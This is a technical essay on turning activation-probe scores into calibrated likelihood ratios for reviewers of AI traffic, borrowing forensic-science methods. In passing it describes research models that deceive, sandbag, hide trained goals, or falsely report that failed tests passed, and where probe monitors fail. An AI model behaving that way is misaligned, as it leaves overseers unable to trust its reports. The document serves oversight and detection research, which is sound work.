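# Reporting activation-probe scores as calibrated evidence for human decision-makers

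## What a probe score says and what a decision-maker needs to know

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and outputs a score. Developers train each probe to detect one kind of event, such as a user asking for help with a cyberattack or a model deceiving the person it works for. A high score means the activations resemble those from known examples of the event.

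Several large AI companies now run probes on live traffic. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the research behind the probes that Google DeepMind deployed against misuse of its Gemini models. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a probe that screens every exchange before any more compute-intensive check runs. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) puts activation probes at "layer 0", the bottom layer of the system that monitors the company's internal traffic.

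A decision-maker acting on a probe score needs to know the probability that the event happened. They cannot determine this from the score alone, because the probability also depends on how common the event is. Forensic scientists faced the same problem with fingerprints and DNA, and the likelihood ratio, their usual tool for handling it, also applies fairly well to probes.

### How activations become a score

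A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token and passes the list to the next layer. Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 80 layers, each of which computes 8,192 activations per token. Anthropic describes activations as ordinarily "used, then discarded". They carry information about the text, including whether a request resembles harmful ones, and a classifier can learn to extract it.

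The simplest such classifier is a linear probe. Its developer collects texts with known labels, runs them through the model and saves the activations at one layer, usually near the middle of the stack. Training then assigns one weight to each position in the list. Given a new text, the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the products, which yields one number per token. It then averages over the tokens:

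f = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

Here n is the number of tokens, xⱼ is the list of activations for token j, w is the list of weights, and w·xⱼ is the sum of their products. The raw output f is the score. Many probes also add a constant to f and apply the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights and the constant until the result is close to 1 for texts that contain the event and close to 0 for the rest. The output then looks like a probability, and an interface can display it as a percentage even if nobody has checked that it is a probability.

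Averaging over tokens works poorly on long texts, because a short dangerous passage has little effect on the average. Kramár and colleagues found that a linear probe with averaging missed 99% of the attacks they had hidden in very long prompts. Other probes take the maximum over tokens or short windows of tokens, or learn which tokens to weight most. Two probes built for the same purpose can therefore give the same text different scores, so a reader can't interpret a raw score without knowing which probe produced it.

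The main attraction of probes is their low cost, since they work on activations that the model has already computed. Kramár and colleagues note that having a second language model read every conversation might double the cost if that model is about as capable as the first. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) tests probes that look for conversations that might lead to significant harm. One of the best designs needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 140 billion to run Llama-3.3-70B over the text a second time. Anthropic's first generation of separate classifiers raised its computing costs by 23.7%, while the newer system, with a probe at the front, adds about 1%.

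Probes also perform fairly well for how little compute they use. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes did about as well as medium-sized language models prompted or fine-tuned for the same task. More recently, *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested probes for falsehood on SHADE-Arena, a set of tasks in which a model may attempt sabotage, and the probes beat the competing monitors on two of the three largest models. But probes can also make mistakes that no human reader would. One of the test prompts that McKenzie and colleagues wrote by hand asked whether it was wrong to collect a food delivery through the emergency exit. The probe classed the prompt as high-stakes until they removed the word "emergency".

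### Ranking cases and measuring evidence

Any report on a score compares two mutually exclusive hypotheses. H1 is that the monitored event occurred, and H2 is the alternative, in the simplest case that it did not. Discrimination is how well the scores separate H1 cases from H2 cases. Researchers usually summarise it by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen H1 case scores higher than a randomly chosen H2 case, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. McKenzie and colleagues report an average AUROC above 0.91 over six collections of conversations, and the best probes in *Telling FIBS* reached 0.98 on the model Kimi K3.

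The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a developer could double every score, cube it or add a hundred to it without changing the AUROC. An AUROC, however high, therefore doesn't show how strongly a score of 3 counts as evidence. Gao (2026) writes in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that an operator "does not deploy an AUROC" but a score, a rule for combining scores and a threshold for acting on them.

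The missing property is calibration, the agreement between the strength of evidence a system states and the strength its outputs turn out to have when checked against known cases. For a displayed probability, the check is simple in principle. Of all the cases that display 80%, about 80% should be H1 cases. McKenzie and colleagues ran this check and found that their probes' figures were mostly too low, by an amount that varied between collections. The same probes discriminated well but were imperfectly calibrated, which is common enough that nobody should infer one property from the other.

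Even a perfect result on that check holds only for a given mix of cases, including its base rate. The base rate is the share of all cases, whatever their scores, in which H1 is true. If a company's models handle a million requests and a thousand of them seek help with an attack, the base rate is 1 in 1,000.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The likelihood ratio (LR) is the probability of the observed score if H1 is true, divided by its probability if H2 is true. It separates the evidence in the score from the base rate. An LR of 1 means the score is equally probable under both hypotheses and so is not evidence for either. Values above 1 favour H1, and values below 1 favour H2.

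Combining the LR with the base rate is easiest in odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so a base rate of 1 in 1,000 corresponds to prior odds of 1 to 999. Bayes' rule then takes the form

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

where the posterior odds are the odds of H1 after the score is known. To get back to a probability, divide the posterior odds by one plus the posterior odds. That last step works only if H1 and H2 cover every possibility. Lund and Iyer (2022), in *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication*, give a quick illustration: prior odds of 0.1 and a likelihood ratio of 100 make posterior odds of 10. They stress that the rule is an "if-then" statement. It fixes how the three quantities must fit together and leaves open what the first two should be.

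A probe's likelihood ratio depends on how it scores each kind of case, which a developer can study on cases collected for the purpose, with the kinds mixed in any proportion. The prior odds depend on how common each kind is in the traffic, or on whatever else is known about the particular case.

### A worked example: 98% and 5%

In this invented example with simplified numbers, a probe monitors requests for one kind of misuse. Its scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in both groups, with a mean of 0 for H2 cases and 2 for H1 cases. The AUROC is 0.92, and H1 is true in 1 case in 1,000. The probe's performance is realistic. With a threshold that 1% of H2 cases exceed, it would detect 37% of H1 cases, and McKenzie and colleagues' best probe detected 43% at the same false positive rate.

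One request scores 3. Its likelihood ratio (LR) is the height of the H1 bell curve at that score divided by the height of the H2 curve. The score is one standard deviation above the H1 mean, where the curve's height is 0.242, and three above the H2 mean, where the height is 0.00443, so the LR is about 55. For these two curves, LR = e^(2s − 2), where s is the score, so each extra point multiplies the LR by about 7.4. A score of 1, halfway between the means, has an LR of exactly 1.

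Suppose the developer trained the probe on equal numbers of H1 and H2 cases and shows reviewers the sigmoid output. With enough training data, that output approaches σ(2s − 2). For a score of 3, this is σ(4), or 98%. A reviewer who sees "98%" will naturally conclude that the request is almost certainly misuse.

Bayes' rule gives a very different answer:

posterior odds = (1/999) × 54.6 = 0.055

which is a probability of about 5%. Counting cases makes the reason plain. Take a million cases and look only at those that score very close to 3, between 2.95 and 3.05. About 2.4% of all H1 cases fall in that band, and about 0.044% of all H2 cases.

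| One million cases | H1 cases scoring about 3 | H2 cases scoring about 3 | Share that are H1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training mix: 500,000 H1, 500,000 H2 | 12,100 | 222 | 98% |
| Live traffic: 1,000 H1, 999,000 H2 | 24 | 444 | 5% |

In live traffic, H2 cases very seldom score 3, but they are 999 times as common as H1 cases, so H2 cases that score 3 outnumber H1 cases that do by about 18 to 1.

The probe's 98% is the correct probability for the mix of cases it learned from, and the error is applying it to a different mix. With equal numbers of both kinds, the prior odds are 1, so the posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio of 55 to 1, which is a probability of 98%. Even if no probability is displayed, a reader makes the same mistake if they hear "this score is 55 times more probable if H1 is true" and take it to mean that H1 is 55 times more probable than H2. Statisticians call this error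 the transposed conditional, and lawyers call it the prosecutor's fallacy.

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with biological weapons, using about 70,000 prompts split evenly between harmful and harmless. They also assume that harmful inputs make up a negligible share of real traffic. An even split makes sense for training, because 70,000 prompts drawn at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 would contain only about 70 harmful ones, too few to learn much from. It misleads only when someone reads the probe's output as the probability that a prompt in live traffic is harmful.

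The measured results of McKenzie and colleagues show the same gap. At the threshold where their best probe detected 43% of high-stakes conversations, it also flagged 1% of the others, so a flag was 43 times more probable for a high-stakes conversation. They tested on balanced collections, where that ratio makes about 98% of flags correct. If only 1 conversation in 1,000 were high-stakes, a million conversations would produce 430 correct flags and 9,990 false ones, and about 4% would be correct. (High-stakes conversations, which include ordinary medical questions, are presumably a good deal more common than that; the low figure is there for comparison with the invented example.)

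A detector's precision is the share of its flags that are correct. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) gives the formula, which is Bayes' rule written with rates: precision = (π × detection rate) / (π × detection rate + (1 − π) × false-positive rate). Here π is the base rate, and the detection and false-positive rates are the shares of H1 and H2 cases, respectively, that score above the threshold.

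*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) tested one detector on three pools of data to see what happens when a user ignores that formula. In the first pool, every case was positive, so false alarms were impossible and precision was 100%. In the second, 82% of cases were positive and precision was 91%. In the third, 10.5% were positive and precision fell to 18.3%, close to the 17.7% that the formula predicted from that pool's base rate and detection rate.

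All of this assumes that the two score distributions stay the same when the base rate changes. If attackers change their methods, or harmless users start asking different questions, the likelihood ratio itself changes, and correcting the base rate will not account for that.

### Who receives the score

A program usually receives the score first. In the system Anthropic describes, exchanges that the probe flags go to a stronger classifier for a final judgement. Kramár and colleagues tested a similar system with two cut-offs. It uses the probe's classification when the score is very low or very high and sends the uncertain cases in between to a language model. For AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, Gao lists the possible responses to an alarm as stopping the agent's run, escalating the request or calling in a human. Because an automated rule can't investigate a case or take an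 explanation into account, its designer has to decide in advance which response would do more good than harm at each possible score. That requires knowing the probability of H1 at each score in the traffic the rule will be applied to.

People come later in the process. In OpenAI's system, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation come between the probes and the human response. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, also places human review after monitoring, as an alternative to automated safeguards. A human reviewer has one case open and must decide whether to close it, look further or pass it on. Unlike the rule, the reviewer can read the conversation and weigh its content alongside the score. A bare "98%" discourages this by making the question look settled.

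An incident team, by contrast, must establish whether something happened, how far it spread and what to shut off, and it often starts with its own grounds for suspicion, such as an odd entry in an access log. If those grounds alone put the probability of H1 at 1 in 10, a score of 3 raises the odds from 1:9 to about 6:1, a probability of 86%. The same score from the same probe, with the same likelihood ratio, gave a probability of 5% in the routine case. Both readers can use a report that gives the likelihood ratio, but a probability reported alone depends on a base rate that the reader may not know.

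However, the starting odds must not already include the score. Suppose reviewers in the invented example see only cases that score above 3. About 159 H1 cases and 1,350 H2 cases per million pass that filter, so roughly 1 in 10 of the cases they open is real. A reviewer who learns this rate from experience, uses it as the base rate and multiplies the odds by 55 for a case that scored just over 3 will get about 87%. The correct probability is still about 5%. The reviewer's figure is too high because it counts the score twice, once in the filtered base rate and once in the multiplication.

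Forensic science is a useful model because it divides the same work between experts and decision-makers. A laboratory can study how often a fingerprint or DNA profile would match under each of two accounts of a crime, but it does not hear the other evidence, and the court decides the verdict. Lund and Iyer, statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, quote the forensic scientist Ian Evett making this distinction as early as 1987. He said the court wants to know how probable it is that the suspect was at the scene, while the scientist should address how probable the evidence is if the suspect was not. The probe's developer is roughly in the laboratory's position, and the reviewer, incident team or rule designer is in the court's position. Forensic science also offers decades of work on testing likelihood ratios, and a cautionary record of experts overstating them.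 Lund and Iyer object to one common reading of the division, in which the court simply multiplies its own prior odds by the expert's ratio. They regard the ratio as the expert's opinion and argue that a rational recipient would ask how often the expert's method produces such a result when each hypothesis is true, which requires performance data more than a single number. The objection has less force against a ratio that comes from scoring labelled cases, because the recipient can inspect the cases, but someone still had to choose them and define H1 and H2.

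## Choosing the two hypotheses and collecting cases of each

A likelihood ratio can be interpreted only if both of the hypotheses it compares are stated. Suppose the probe in the worked example monitors for help with cyberattacks. The request's score of 3 could be evidence about whether the user asked for attack code, whether the model supplied it, or whether the user means to attack someone. It may be good evidence about the request but poor evidence about the user's plans. The ratio also depends on which cases the developer collects to represent each hypothesis, and careless collection can make a score look ten times as informative as it is.

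### Four levels of question in forensic science

Forensic scientists sort such questions into levels. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Guidance* (2026), which covers forensic work for the criminal courts of England and Wales, distinguishes four, here from the bottom up:

- Sub-source: whose DNA is this? The level exists only in DNA work, where the laboratory may be unable to attribute the DNA to a particular material such as blood.
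- Source: where did a trace come from? For instance, did the glass on a jacket come from the broken shop window?
- Activity: what did someone do? Did the wearer of the jacket break the window?
- Offence: was it a crime? This level includes legal elements such as intent, recklessness and dishonesty.

The same finding is usually weaker evidence about the higher levels. The glass may match the window even if the wearer only stood nearby while someone else broke it. An opinion about the activity therefore needs data on how glass transfers to clothing and how long it stays there, and an account of the circumstances. If the account changes, the opinion may change too. The Forensic Science Regulator still wants experts to address activities where they can, because this often helps the court most.

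The court decides offence-level questions. An expert can give evidence of a wound, for example, but can't infer a "wounding", which has a legal definition. If a lawyer presses an expert to go further, "apologetic silence is preferable to giving misleading answers", as a judge quoted in the guidance put it. Experts should state which level their findings address, and it may help to list those they do not.

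### A similar ladder for probes

Probe reports could follow the same practice. The ladder below is this reference's own loose analogy, since the Regulator's guidance does not cover probes and the sub-source level applies only to DNA.

| Level | H1 for a misuse probe | H1 for a deception probe | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | The activations resemble those from known attack requests | The activations resemble those from known lies | Compute the score |
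| Text | The user asks for working attack code | The reply contains a false statement | Read the conversation and check the facts |
| Conduct | The model supplied working attack code | The model told the user the opposite of what its tools had reported | Compare the reply with logs, or run the code |
| Intent | The user meant to attack someone | The model meant to mislead the user | Disputed, at least for models |

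People use the word "deception" for all four rows, which makes it easy to claim too much. A dashboard message such as "deception features active" describes activations. It gives a reviewer no evidence about the reply until someone has studied how often such activations accompany false statements and how often they accompany true ones.

A developer works out the ratio from reference data, a set of known cases, and the labels on those cases determine the level at which the ratio applies. If annotators labelled each case by reading the user's request, the ratio is about the request, even if the product is called an "attack detector". To move up a level, the developer needs cases labelled at that level or a separate argument set out in the report. Most probe reports probably belong at the text or conduct level. The reviewer or the incident team is better placed to judge intent, because they can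 look at an account's history or question the user.

### Writing the pair

The Regulator requires the two hypotheses to be mutually exclusive and allows more than one pair per case. In the worked example, H1 could be "the user asks for working code or step-by-step instructions for breaking into someone else's computer system", and H2 could be "the user asks for something else, including defensive security work, teaching and fiction about hacking". Neither hypothesis mentions the score, and two annotators who see only the conversation should mostly agree on which is true. Both hypotheses cover a single request, though a developer could choose a whole task instead. This choice matters more once alarms take up reviewers' time.

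Wording can imply a higher-level hypothesis without stating it. The Forensic Science Regulator warns experts that "gripped" and "throttled" may describe the same movement but convey very different things to a court. In a probe report, "asked for exploit code" is safer than "attempted an attack", and "stated something false" is safer than "lied".

H2 is harder to choose than H1, because H1 can be false in so many ways. When a suspect refuses to comment, a forensic expert has to supply an alternative on the suspect's behalf, and the obvious one is a bare denial. The Regulator notes that a bare denial may tend to maximise the likelihood ratio, and asks the expert to say so in the report and to offer a new evaluation if the defence later gives an account. The same problem nearly always arises with a probe report, because nobody has asked the user for an account when the score comes in.

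### Hard innocent cases

The worked example shows why a bare denial has this effect. In a million live requests, 444 H2 cases scored about 3. Suppose 400 of those came from 20,000 requests by people who defend networks, teach security or write thrillers, and the other 44 came from the remaining 979,000 H2 requests, on subjects such as recipes and spreadsheets. About 2.4% of H1 cases score about 3. The likelihood ratio compares that rate with the rate among H2 cases, so it depends heavily on which H2 cases the developer collects.

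| H2 cases in the reference data | Share scoring about 3 | Likelihood ratio at a score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests only | 0.0045% | 540 |
| Both kinds, in their real proportions | 0.044% | 55 |
| Security work, teaching and fiction only | 2.0% | 1.2 |

A developer who collects only everyday requests overstates the evidence tenfold. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a likelihood ratio of 540 gives a probability of 35% instead of the correct 5% or so. This error is hard to detect from the AUROC, because leaving out 2% of the H2 cases can raise it from 0.92 to at most 0.94.

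The middle row is the right one for live traffic. The probability of a score under H2 is an average over all the kinds of H2 case, weighted by how common each kind is:

p(score | H2) = w₁ · p(score | kind 1) + w₂ · p(score | kind 2) + …

Here the weights w add up to 1, so a developer can collect H1 and H2 cases in any ratio, but the mix of kinds within H2 must match the traffic. Hard cases are rare but make up most of the high-scoring H2 cases, so it makes sense to collect extra ones. The calculation must then weight them back down to their real share.

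The bottom row is the right one for some readers. If a reviewer already knows that the account belongs to a company that tests its clients' defences, the realistic alternative to an attack request is a defensive request, and a score of 3 barely helps distinguish the two. Both 55 and 1.2 are correct ratios for that score, but they use different H2s, so a report has to print H2 next to the ratio.

Existing detectors do badly on hard innocent cases. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) ran WildGuard, a language model trained to flag harmful content, on harmless prompts written to look harmful, and it flagged 75% of them. Even if it also flagged every harmful prompt, a flag would be only 1.3 times as probable for a harmful prompt as for one of these harmless ones.

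### An audit of what compliance detectors read

Sadhu and colleagues mainly studied a different set of detectors, which are supposed to identify whether a case breaks a written rule. In one of their examples, a rule requires a company to delete personal data within 90 days, and the company keeps it for 400. A detector could flag this case by comparing the number with the rule, or just by reacting to a story that sounds like wrongdoing. Ordinary accuracy figures can't distinguish these two methods if all the innocent cases sound innocent.

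The team built a probe from the difference between the average activations of compliant and violating cases, and tested it on a benchmark covering 20 areas of regulation. Its average AUROC was 0.952. They then rebuilt it with the rules altered or missing:

| What the probe received | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Rule and scenario | 0.952 |
| Scenario with no rule | 0.955 |
| Scenario with a rule from an unrelated field | 0.955 |
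| Rule with no scenario | 0.563 |

The rule made no difference. Much cruder methods came close to the probe's result. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.896, and a direction in the activations that separates positive film reviews from negative ones reached 0.914.

To rule out such shortcuts, the team wrote 200 sets of four cases. Each set pairs both of two rules with both of two scenarios, and each scenario breaks one rule and complies with the other, so neither the rule nor the scenario alone determines the answer. The original kind of probe scored between 0.50 and 0.54 on these cases, which is close to guessing, and the best probe trained on the new cases reached 0.670. A guard model that takes the rule as an input scored 0.535. In a separate test, that guard named the relevant clause 91–95% of the time, yet replacing the clause with one that permitted the conduct changed only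 7.1% of its verdicts. A language model that reasoned step by step reached 0.849 on 40 of the sets, so the task is solvable, though the sample is small.

The probes in this audit used activations from models of at most 8 billion parameters, and probes on larger models may do better. Still, the result shows how much the strength of the evidence can depend on the choice of H2. These scores discriminate well if H2 is "an ordinary compliant case", but if H2 is "a similar-sounding case that the rule allows", the likelihood ratio will be close to 1 for nearly any score. The Forensic Science Regulator advises that when the ratio would be about 1 whatever the examination found, the expert should tell the client that the method may not be able to address the issue. A compliance probe of this kind could support "the case describes conduct that rules often forbid", but not "the case breaks this rule".

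### The relevant population and the conditions of the case

Forensic voice comparison has an explicit rule for choosing reference data. When police compare a recording of an anonymous threat with a recording of a suspect, the simplest hypotheses are that the same person speaks on both (H1) or that two different people do (H2). *Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison* (Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues, 2021) defines the relevant population as the one the caller would come from if the caller were not the suspect. That population may be a large group, a small one or even one other person. A close match between the recordings is strong evidence for H1 if few people in the population have similar voices, and weak evidence if many do.

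The data must also reflect the conditions of the case. A voice changes when someone whispers, shouts or has a cold, and the recording changes with background noise, the telephone line and the length of the call. Morrison and colleagues apply both requirements to the data used to convert scores into likelihood ratios and to the data used to test the result. The expert decides subjectively whether the match is close enough, and must tell the court so and describe the data well enough for a second expert to disagree. If the expert can't find or produce suitable data, they should not run the comparison.

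For a probe, the relevant population is the set of requests that would reach this model, in this product, if H2 were true. A coding assistant and a homework helper have different innocent users, so they need different H2 cases even if they run on the same model. The conditions to match include the model version, the language, the length of the text, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and whether the model can use tools. Length alone can make a probe fail, as Google DeepMind found when it tested attacks inside very long prompts. All of these conditions may change after release, so cases that match at launch may not match later.

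The high-stakes probes of McKenzie and colleagues suggest how much performance can drop when a probe's training cases differ from the cases it is used on. The team had OpenAI's GPT-4o write about 8,000 training examples by inventing pairs of situations, one with high stakes and one with low stakes, and then writing messages that people in them might send. In one pair, a teacher and her class discover that a chemical plant is dumping waste in the sea, while another class loses interest in its compost bin. The AUROC was above 0.99 on held-out synthetic examples of the same kind, but averaged 0.916 on six outside datasets, which included medical reports, social media posts about mental health and conversations in which a model uses tools.

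That modest drop in AUROC greatly reduces the likelihood ratio. Suppose both groups of scores follow bell curves of equal width, as in the worked example, with means d standard deviations apart. The AUROC then determines d, and a score at the H1 mean has a likelihood ratio of e^(d²/2). An AUROC of 0.99 gives d = 3.3 and a ratio of about 220, while an AUROC of 0.916 gives d = 1.95 and a ratio of about 7. Real scores won't follow the curves exactly, but a developer who used the synthetic cases as reference data could overstate the likelihood ratio for a typical H1 case about thirtyfold.

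Mismatch can also make probabilities too low, which may be why most of the ones these probes displayed were. The base rate can't explain much of this, because the training examples came in pairs and the test collections were half high-stakes. More likely, real conversations scored lower than synthetic ones with similar stakes.

A few labelled examples from the target collection make a probe much better at ranking cases. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report in their own summary that 32 examples raised the average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and that 256 raised it above 0.97. But 32 examples are too few to show how strong the probe's evidence is, because with half of them low-stakes, a single false alarm gives a false-positive rate of 6%.

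Morrison and colleagues recommend measuring the mismatch where possible, and McKenzie and colleagues did so. Their synthetic examples averaged 99 tokens, while the averages for the outside collections ranged from 23 to 804. They also measured how far each collection's vocabulary diverged from the training data, where 0 means identical word frequencies. Held-back synthetic examples scored 0.02, and the outside collections scored between 0.82 and 2.50. But divergence doesn't predict performance very well. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.95 on a collection of harmful requests with a divergence of 1.77, but only 0.90 on short multilingual attack prompts with a divergence of 0.82. Developers can use such measurements, but they still need to apply their own judgement.

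### How wrong labels change the ratio

Even well-matched cases mislead if their labels are wrong. Suppose a share ε of the cases labelled H2 are really H1, and that these errors are random. The measured ratio is then

measured LR = LR / (1 − ε + ε · LR)

If 1% of the cases labelled H2 are really H1 (ε = 0.01), the true ratio of 55 at a score of 3 is measured as about 36, and no measured ratio can exceed 1/ε, which is 100. Errors among the cases labelled H1 mainly distort the ratios at low scores. If 10% of those cases are really H2, the ratio at a score of 3 falls only from 55 to 49, but the ratio at a score of −1 rises from 0.018 to 0.12, which greatly understates how strongly a low score counts against H1.

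Random errors therefore pull every ratio towards 1, which understates the evidence. Errors that correlate with the score are more dangerous because they can overstate it. If the same alarming words raise the probe's score and sway the annotator, the annotator will label harmless requests containing those words as H1. This removes high-scoring harmless requests from the H2 set and inflates the ratio for high scores.

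### What each kind of label can establish

Instructed deception is the easiest way to collect lies. A researcher tells the model to deceive, asks it a question whose answer it knows, and labels the wrong answer a lie. The label reliably identifies replies in which the model followed an instruction to say something false. Only testing can show whether a probe that detects these replies also detects other lies, and the evidence so far is discouraging.

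Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained lie probes for four open-weight models of 24 to 72 billion parameters. They trained the probes on replies to true-or-false statements, counting a reply as a lie if the system prompt told the model to deceive and the model misjudged a statement it otherwise judges correctly. They then tested the probes, without retraining, on three other kinds of lie. In the first, the model denies knowing an answer because the user has announced a harmful purpose. In the second, it gives such a user a different answer from its usual one. In the third, it plays a game in which it claims the opposite of its established description of itself.

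With the most training data and access to all of the models' layers, the probes averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on instructed lies and 0.67 on the new kinds. Under the same bell curves, the ratio for a typical lie falls from about 220 to about 1.2. When the lie was a changed answer to a user with a harmful purpose, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing. More training data often made results on the new kinds worse, and beyond about 560 transcripts their average declined while results on instructed lies kept improving.

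Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes partly learn to detect traces of the instruction to lie. This fits the Llama results, where the drop was smallest for the game, whose prompt can also include an instruction to lie. Data from instructed lies alone support a much less interesting hypothesis, so a developer who has only those should write H1 as "the model follows an instruction to state something false".

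With synthetic text, the developer knows the label because they asked for text that fits it. This makes it easy to cover many topics and produce matched pairs. But the generated text may make the label too obvious. McKenzie and colleagues found that a word-counting classifier correctly classified 88.9% of their training examples. "Crisis" and "crucial" indicated high stakes, while "delightful" and "whiskers" indicated low stakes. They removed examples that relied on such words, but filtering can't add the awkward innocent cases that the model didn't generate.

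Using another model to label cases makes it possible to collect large amounts of real text, but the likelihood ratio then measures evidence about how that model would label a case. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data for the high-stakes probes, so a probe that copied GPT-4o's mistakes would have scored well. The researchers also had GPT-4o rate stakes from 1 to 10 and discarded everything from 4 to 7. This gives cleaner labels, but live traffic includes unclear cases too, and the likelihood ratio has to cover them.

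*Telling FIBS*, whose falsehood probes did well at catching sabotage, also relied on language models to check its labels. Its training set contains 163,016 transcripts, and comparing the labels with Claude Fable 5's judgements gave an error rate of 0.74%. Even at this low rate, no ratio measured on this set can exceed about 134 if the errors fall evenly on true and false statements. The rate also leaves out any mistakes that the labels share with Claude Fable 5's judgements.

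Human labels carry more authority if people agree on the concept. Members of the high-stakes team labelled 20 cases from each test collection. They agreed with GPT-4o on 86.7% of cases but with each other on only 77.6%. For the multilingual attack prompts, which often depend on cultural knowledge, agreement between people was 58%.

These agreement rates limit how strong any probe's evidence can be. If we treat one person's judgement as the truth, and GPT-4o's label matches it 86.7% of the time for both kinds of case, then a probe that predicted GPT-4o's label perfectly would have a likelihood ratio of only 0.867/0.133, or 6.5, for that person's judgement. A second person's label would have a lower ratio, about 3.5. These estimates come from small samples. Disagreement is also presumably more common in unclear cases, so very high scores may well deserve a higher ratio. But when annotators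 disagree this often, a more precise definition of H1 will probably help more than a better probe.

Later outcomes come closest to what decision-makers care about. For example, an investigation may confirm a break-in, or a customer may prove that the owner had authorised the test. Such facts can establish what happened and sometimes help show intent, but they exist only for cases that someone investigated. Suppose reviewers in the worked example open only cases that score above 3 and find 159 of the 1,000 H1 cases. A developer who treats those 159 as typical of H1, and everything else as H2, will calculate a ratio of about 340 instead of 55 for a score just over 3. Reviewing a random sample of low-scoring cases would correct this, but it takes about 1,200 reviews to find each missed H1 case.

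Reference data with outcome labels should contain what the model processed at the time, not a summary written after the result was known. The regulatory cases that Sadhu and colleagues used came with a field stating the result, such as a fine of €725,000. Deleting that field lowered the probe's AUROC only from 0.968 to 0.952, because the rest of the account also revealed the verdict.

### Does intent have a ground truth?

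All these methods assume that there is a fact for the label to record. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that researchers can currently establish such a fact about a language model's intent. They focus on strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something. Labelling a case requires claims about what the model believes and wants. They argue that such claims are difficult to establish at best, and that for current models there may be no determinate fact about what the model believes or wants.

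Some apparent deception may be a reflex. Researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. The model misleads Alice, but probably without trying to influence what she believes, much as an opossum misleads a predator by playing dead. Other cases may be fiction. One prompt in a widely used test casts the model as a Secret Service agent guarding a secure facility who has reason to hide a breach from the President. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its rigid posture and unwavering gaze, which suggests that it treated the prompt as a writing exercise.

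A prompt may also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. If Gemini believed the prompt, "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake, but a simple labelling rule would classify it as a lie.

The objection also affects how to read the results on new kinds of lie. Smith and colleagues examined an early version of the test in which a user announces a harmful purpose and the model changes its answer. Google's Gemma 3 often gave the wrong answer and immediately explained that it had done so on purpose, which suggests it was not trying to deceive the user. *Did you lie?* (2026), by Cooney, Africa and Irving, also reports wrong labels in the harm-pressure tests. Wrong labels may therefore explain some of the probes' failure on those lies.

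One way to avoid judging intent is to label knowing falsehoods, as *Telling FIBS* does. These are statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its purpose in making them. The paper accepts three kinds of evidence that a model believes something: clear evidence in the conversation, the model saying it when under no pressure to say otherwise, or the model being unable to do well in training without learning it. Nearly all the paper's training data rely on the first kind. For example, if a tool reports that a test failed and the model tells the user that it passed, a reader can label the statement a knowing falsehood without judging why the model made it.

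Smith and colleagues consider this approach promising but point out that belief raises many of the same problems as intent. Role-play is again an example, since it's unclear whether a line of fiction counts as a false statement.

A more ambitious approach is to create models whose beliefs the researcher already knows. *Telling FIBS* tested probes on eight models that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Another model can give the same denial honestly, so the words alone don't show which label is correct. The probes distinguished false denials from true ones with an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight models. They did worst, at 0.63, on a model trained to underperform in mathematics.

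The proposed explanation for that failure is that the model may not believe it has the goal unless something reminds it. When the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour, the AUROC rose to 0.93. *Did you lie?* offers further evidence that specially trained models may not hold the beliefs they are supposed to be lying about. The explanation may well be right, but it means researchers can reasonably suspect the label whenever it disagrees with the probe, so the label is no longer an independent test of the probe.

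Another source of labels is the model's written reasoning, which sometimes states a plan to deceive. Smith and colleagues regard such statements as generally unambiguous. But the absence of such a statement is weak evidence of honesty, because a model may deceive without writing the plan down. A developer who labels every case without one as honest will put the hardest H1 cases into the H2 set.

None of the replies yet provides reference data for "the model meant to deceive" that would satisfy a sceptic. A developer can avoid most of the dispute by defining H1 in terms of conduct, for example as "the reply contradicts information that the model received earlier in the conversation". An incident team that needs to know more can rerun the model with the suspected incentive removed, or with a user who already knows the truth, and see whether the false statement disappears.

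## Converting scores into likelihood ratios

Once a developer has labelled cases of both kinds, they need to estimate the likelihood ratio (LR) at each score. This was easy in the worked example, which specified both bell curves. A real developer has a few hundred or a few thousand scores and has to infer the curves, or at least their ratio. Several methods do this, and they tend to agree in the middle of the range, where cases are plentiful, but can disagree badly at the high scores that reviewers care about most.

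### A second model for the conversion

Forensic systems often work in two stages, as *In the context of forensic casework, are there meaningful metrics* (Morrison, 2021) explains. A complex model turns many measurements into one score, and a simple model turns that score into a likelihood ratio. A probe can serve as the first stage. The second stage should have very few parameters, and the developer should fit it on cases not used to train the probe.

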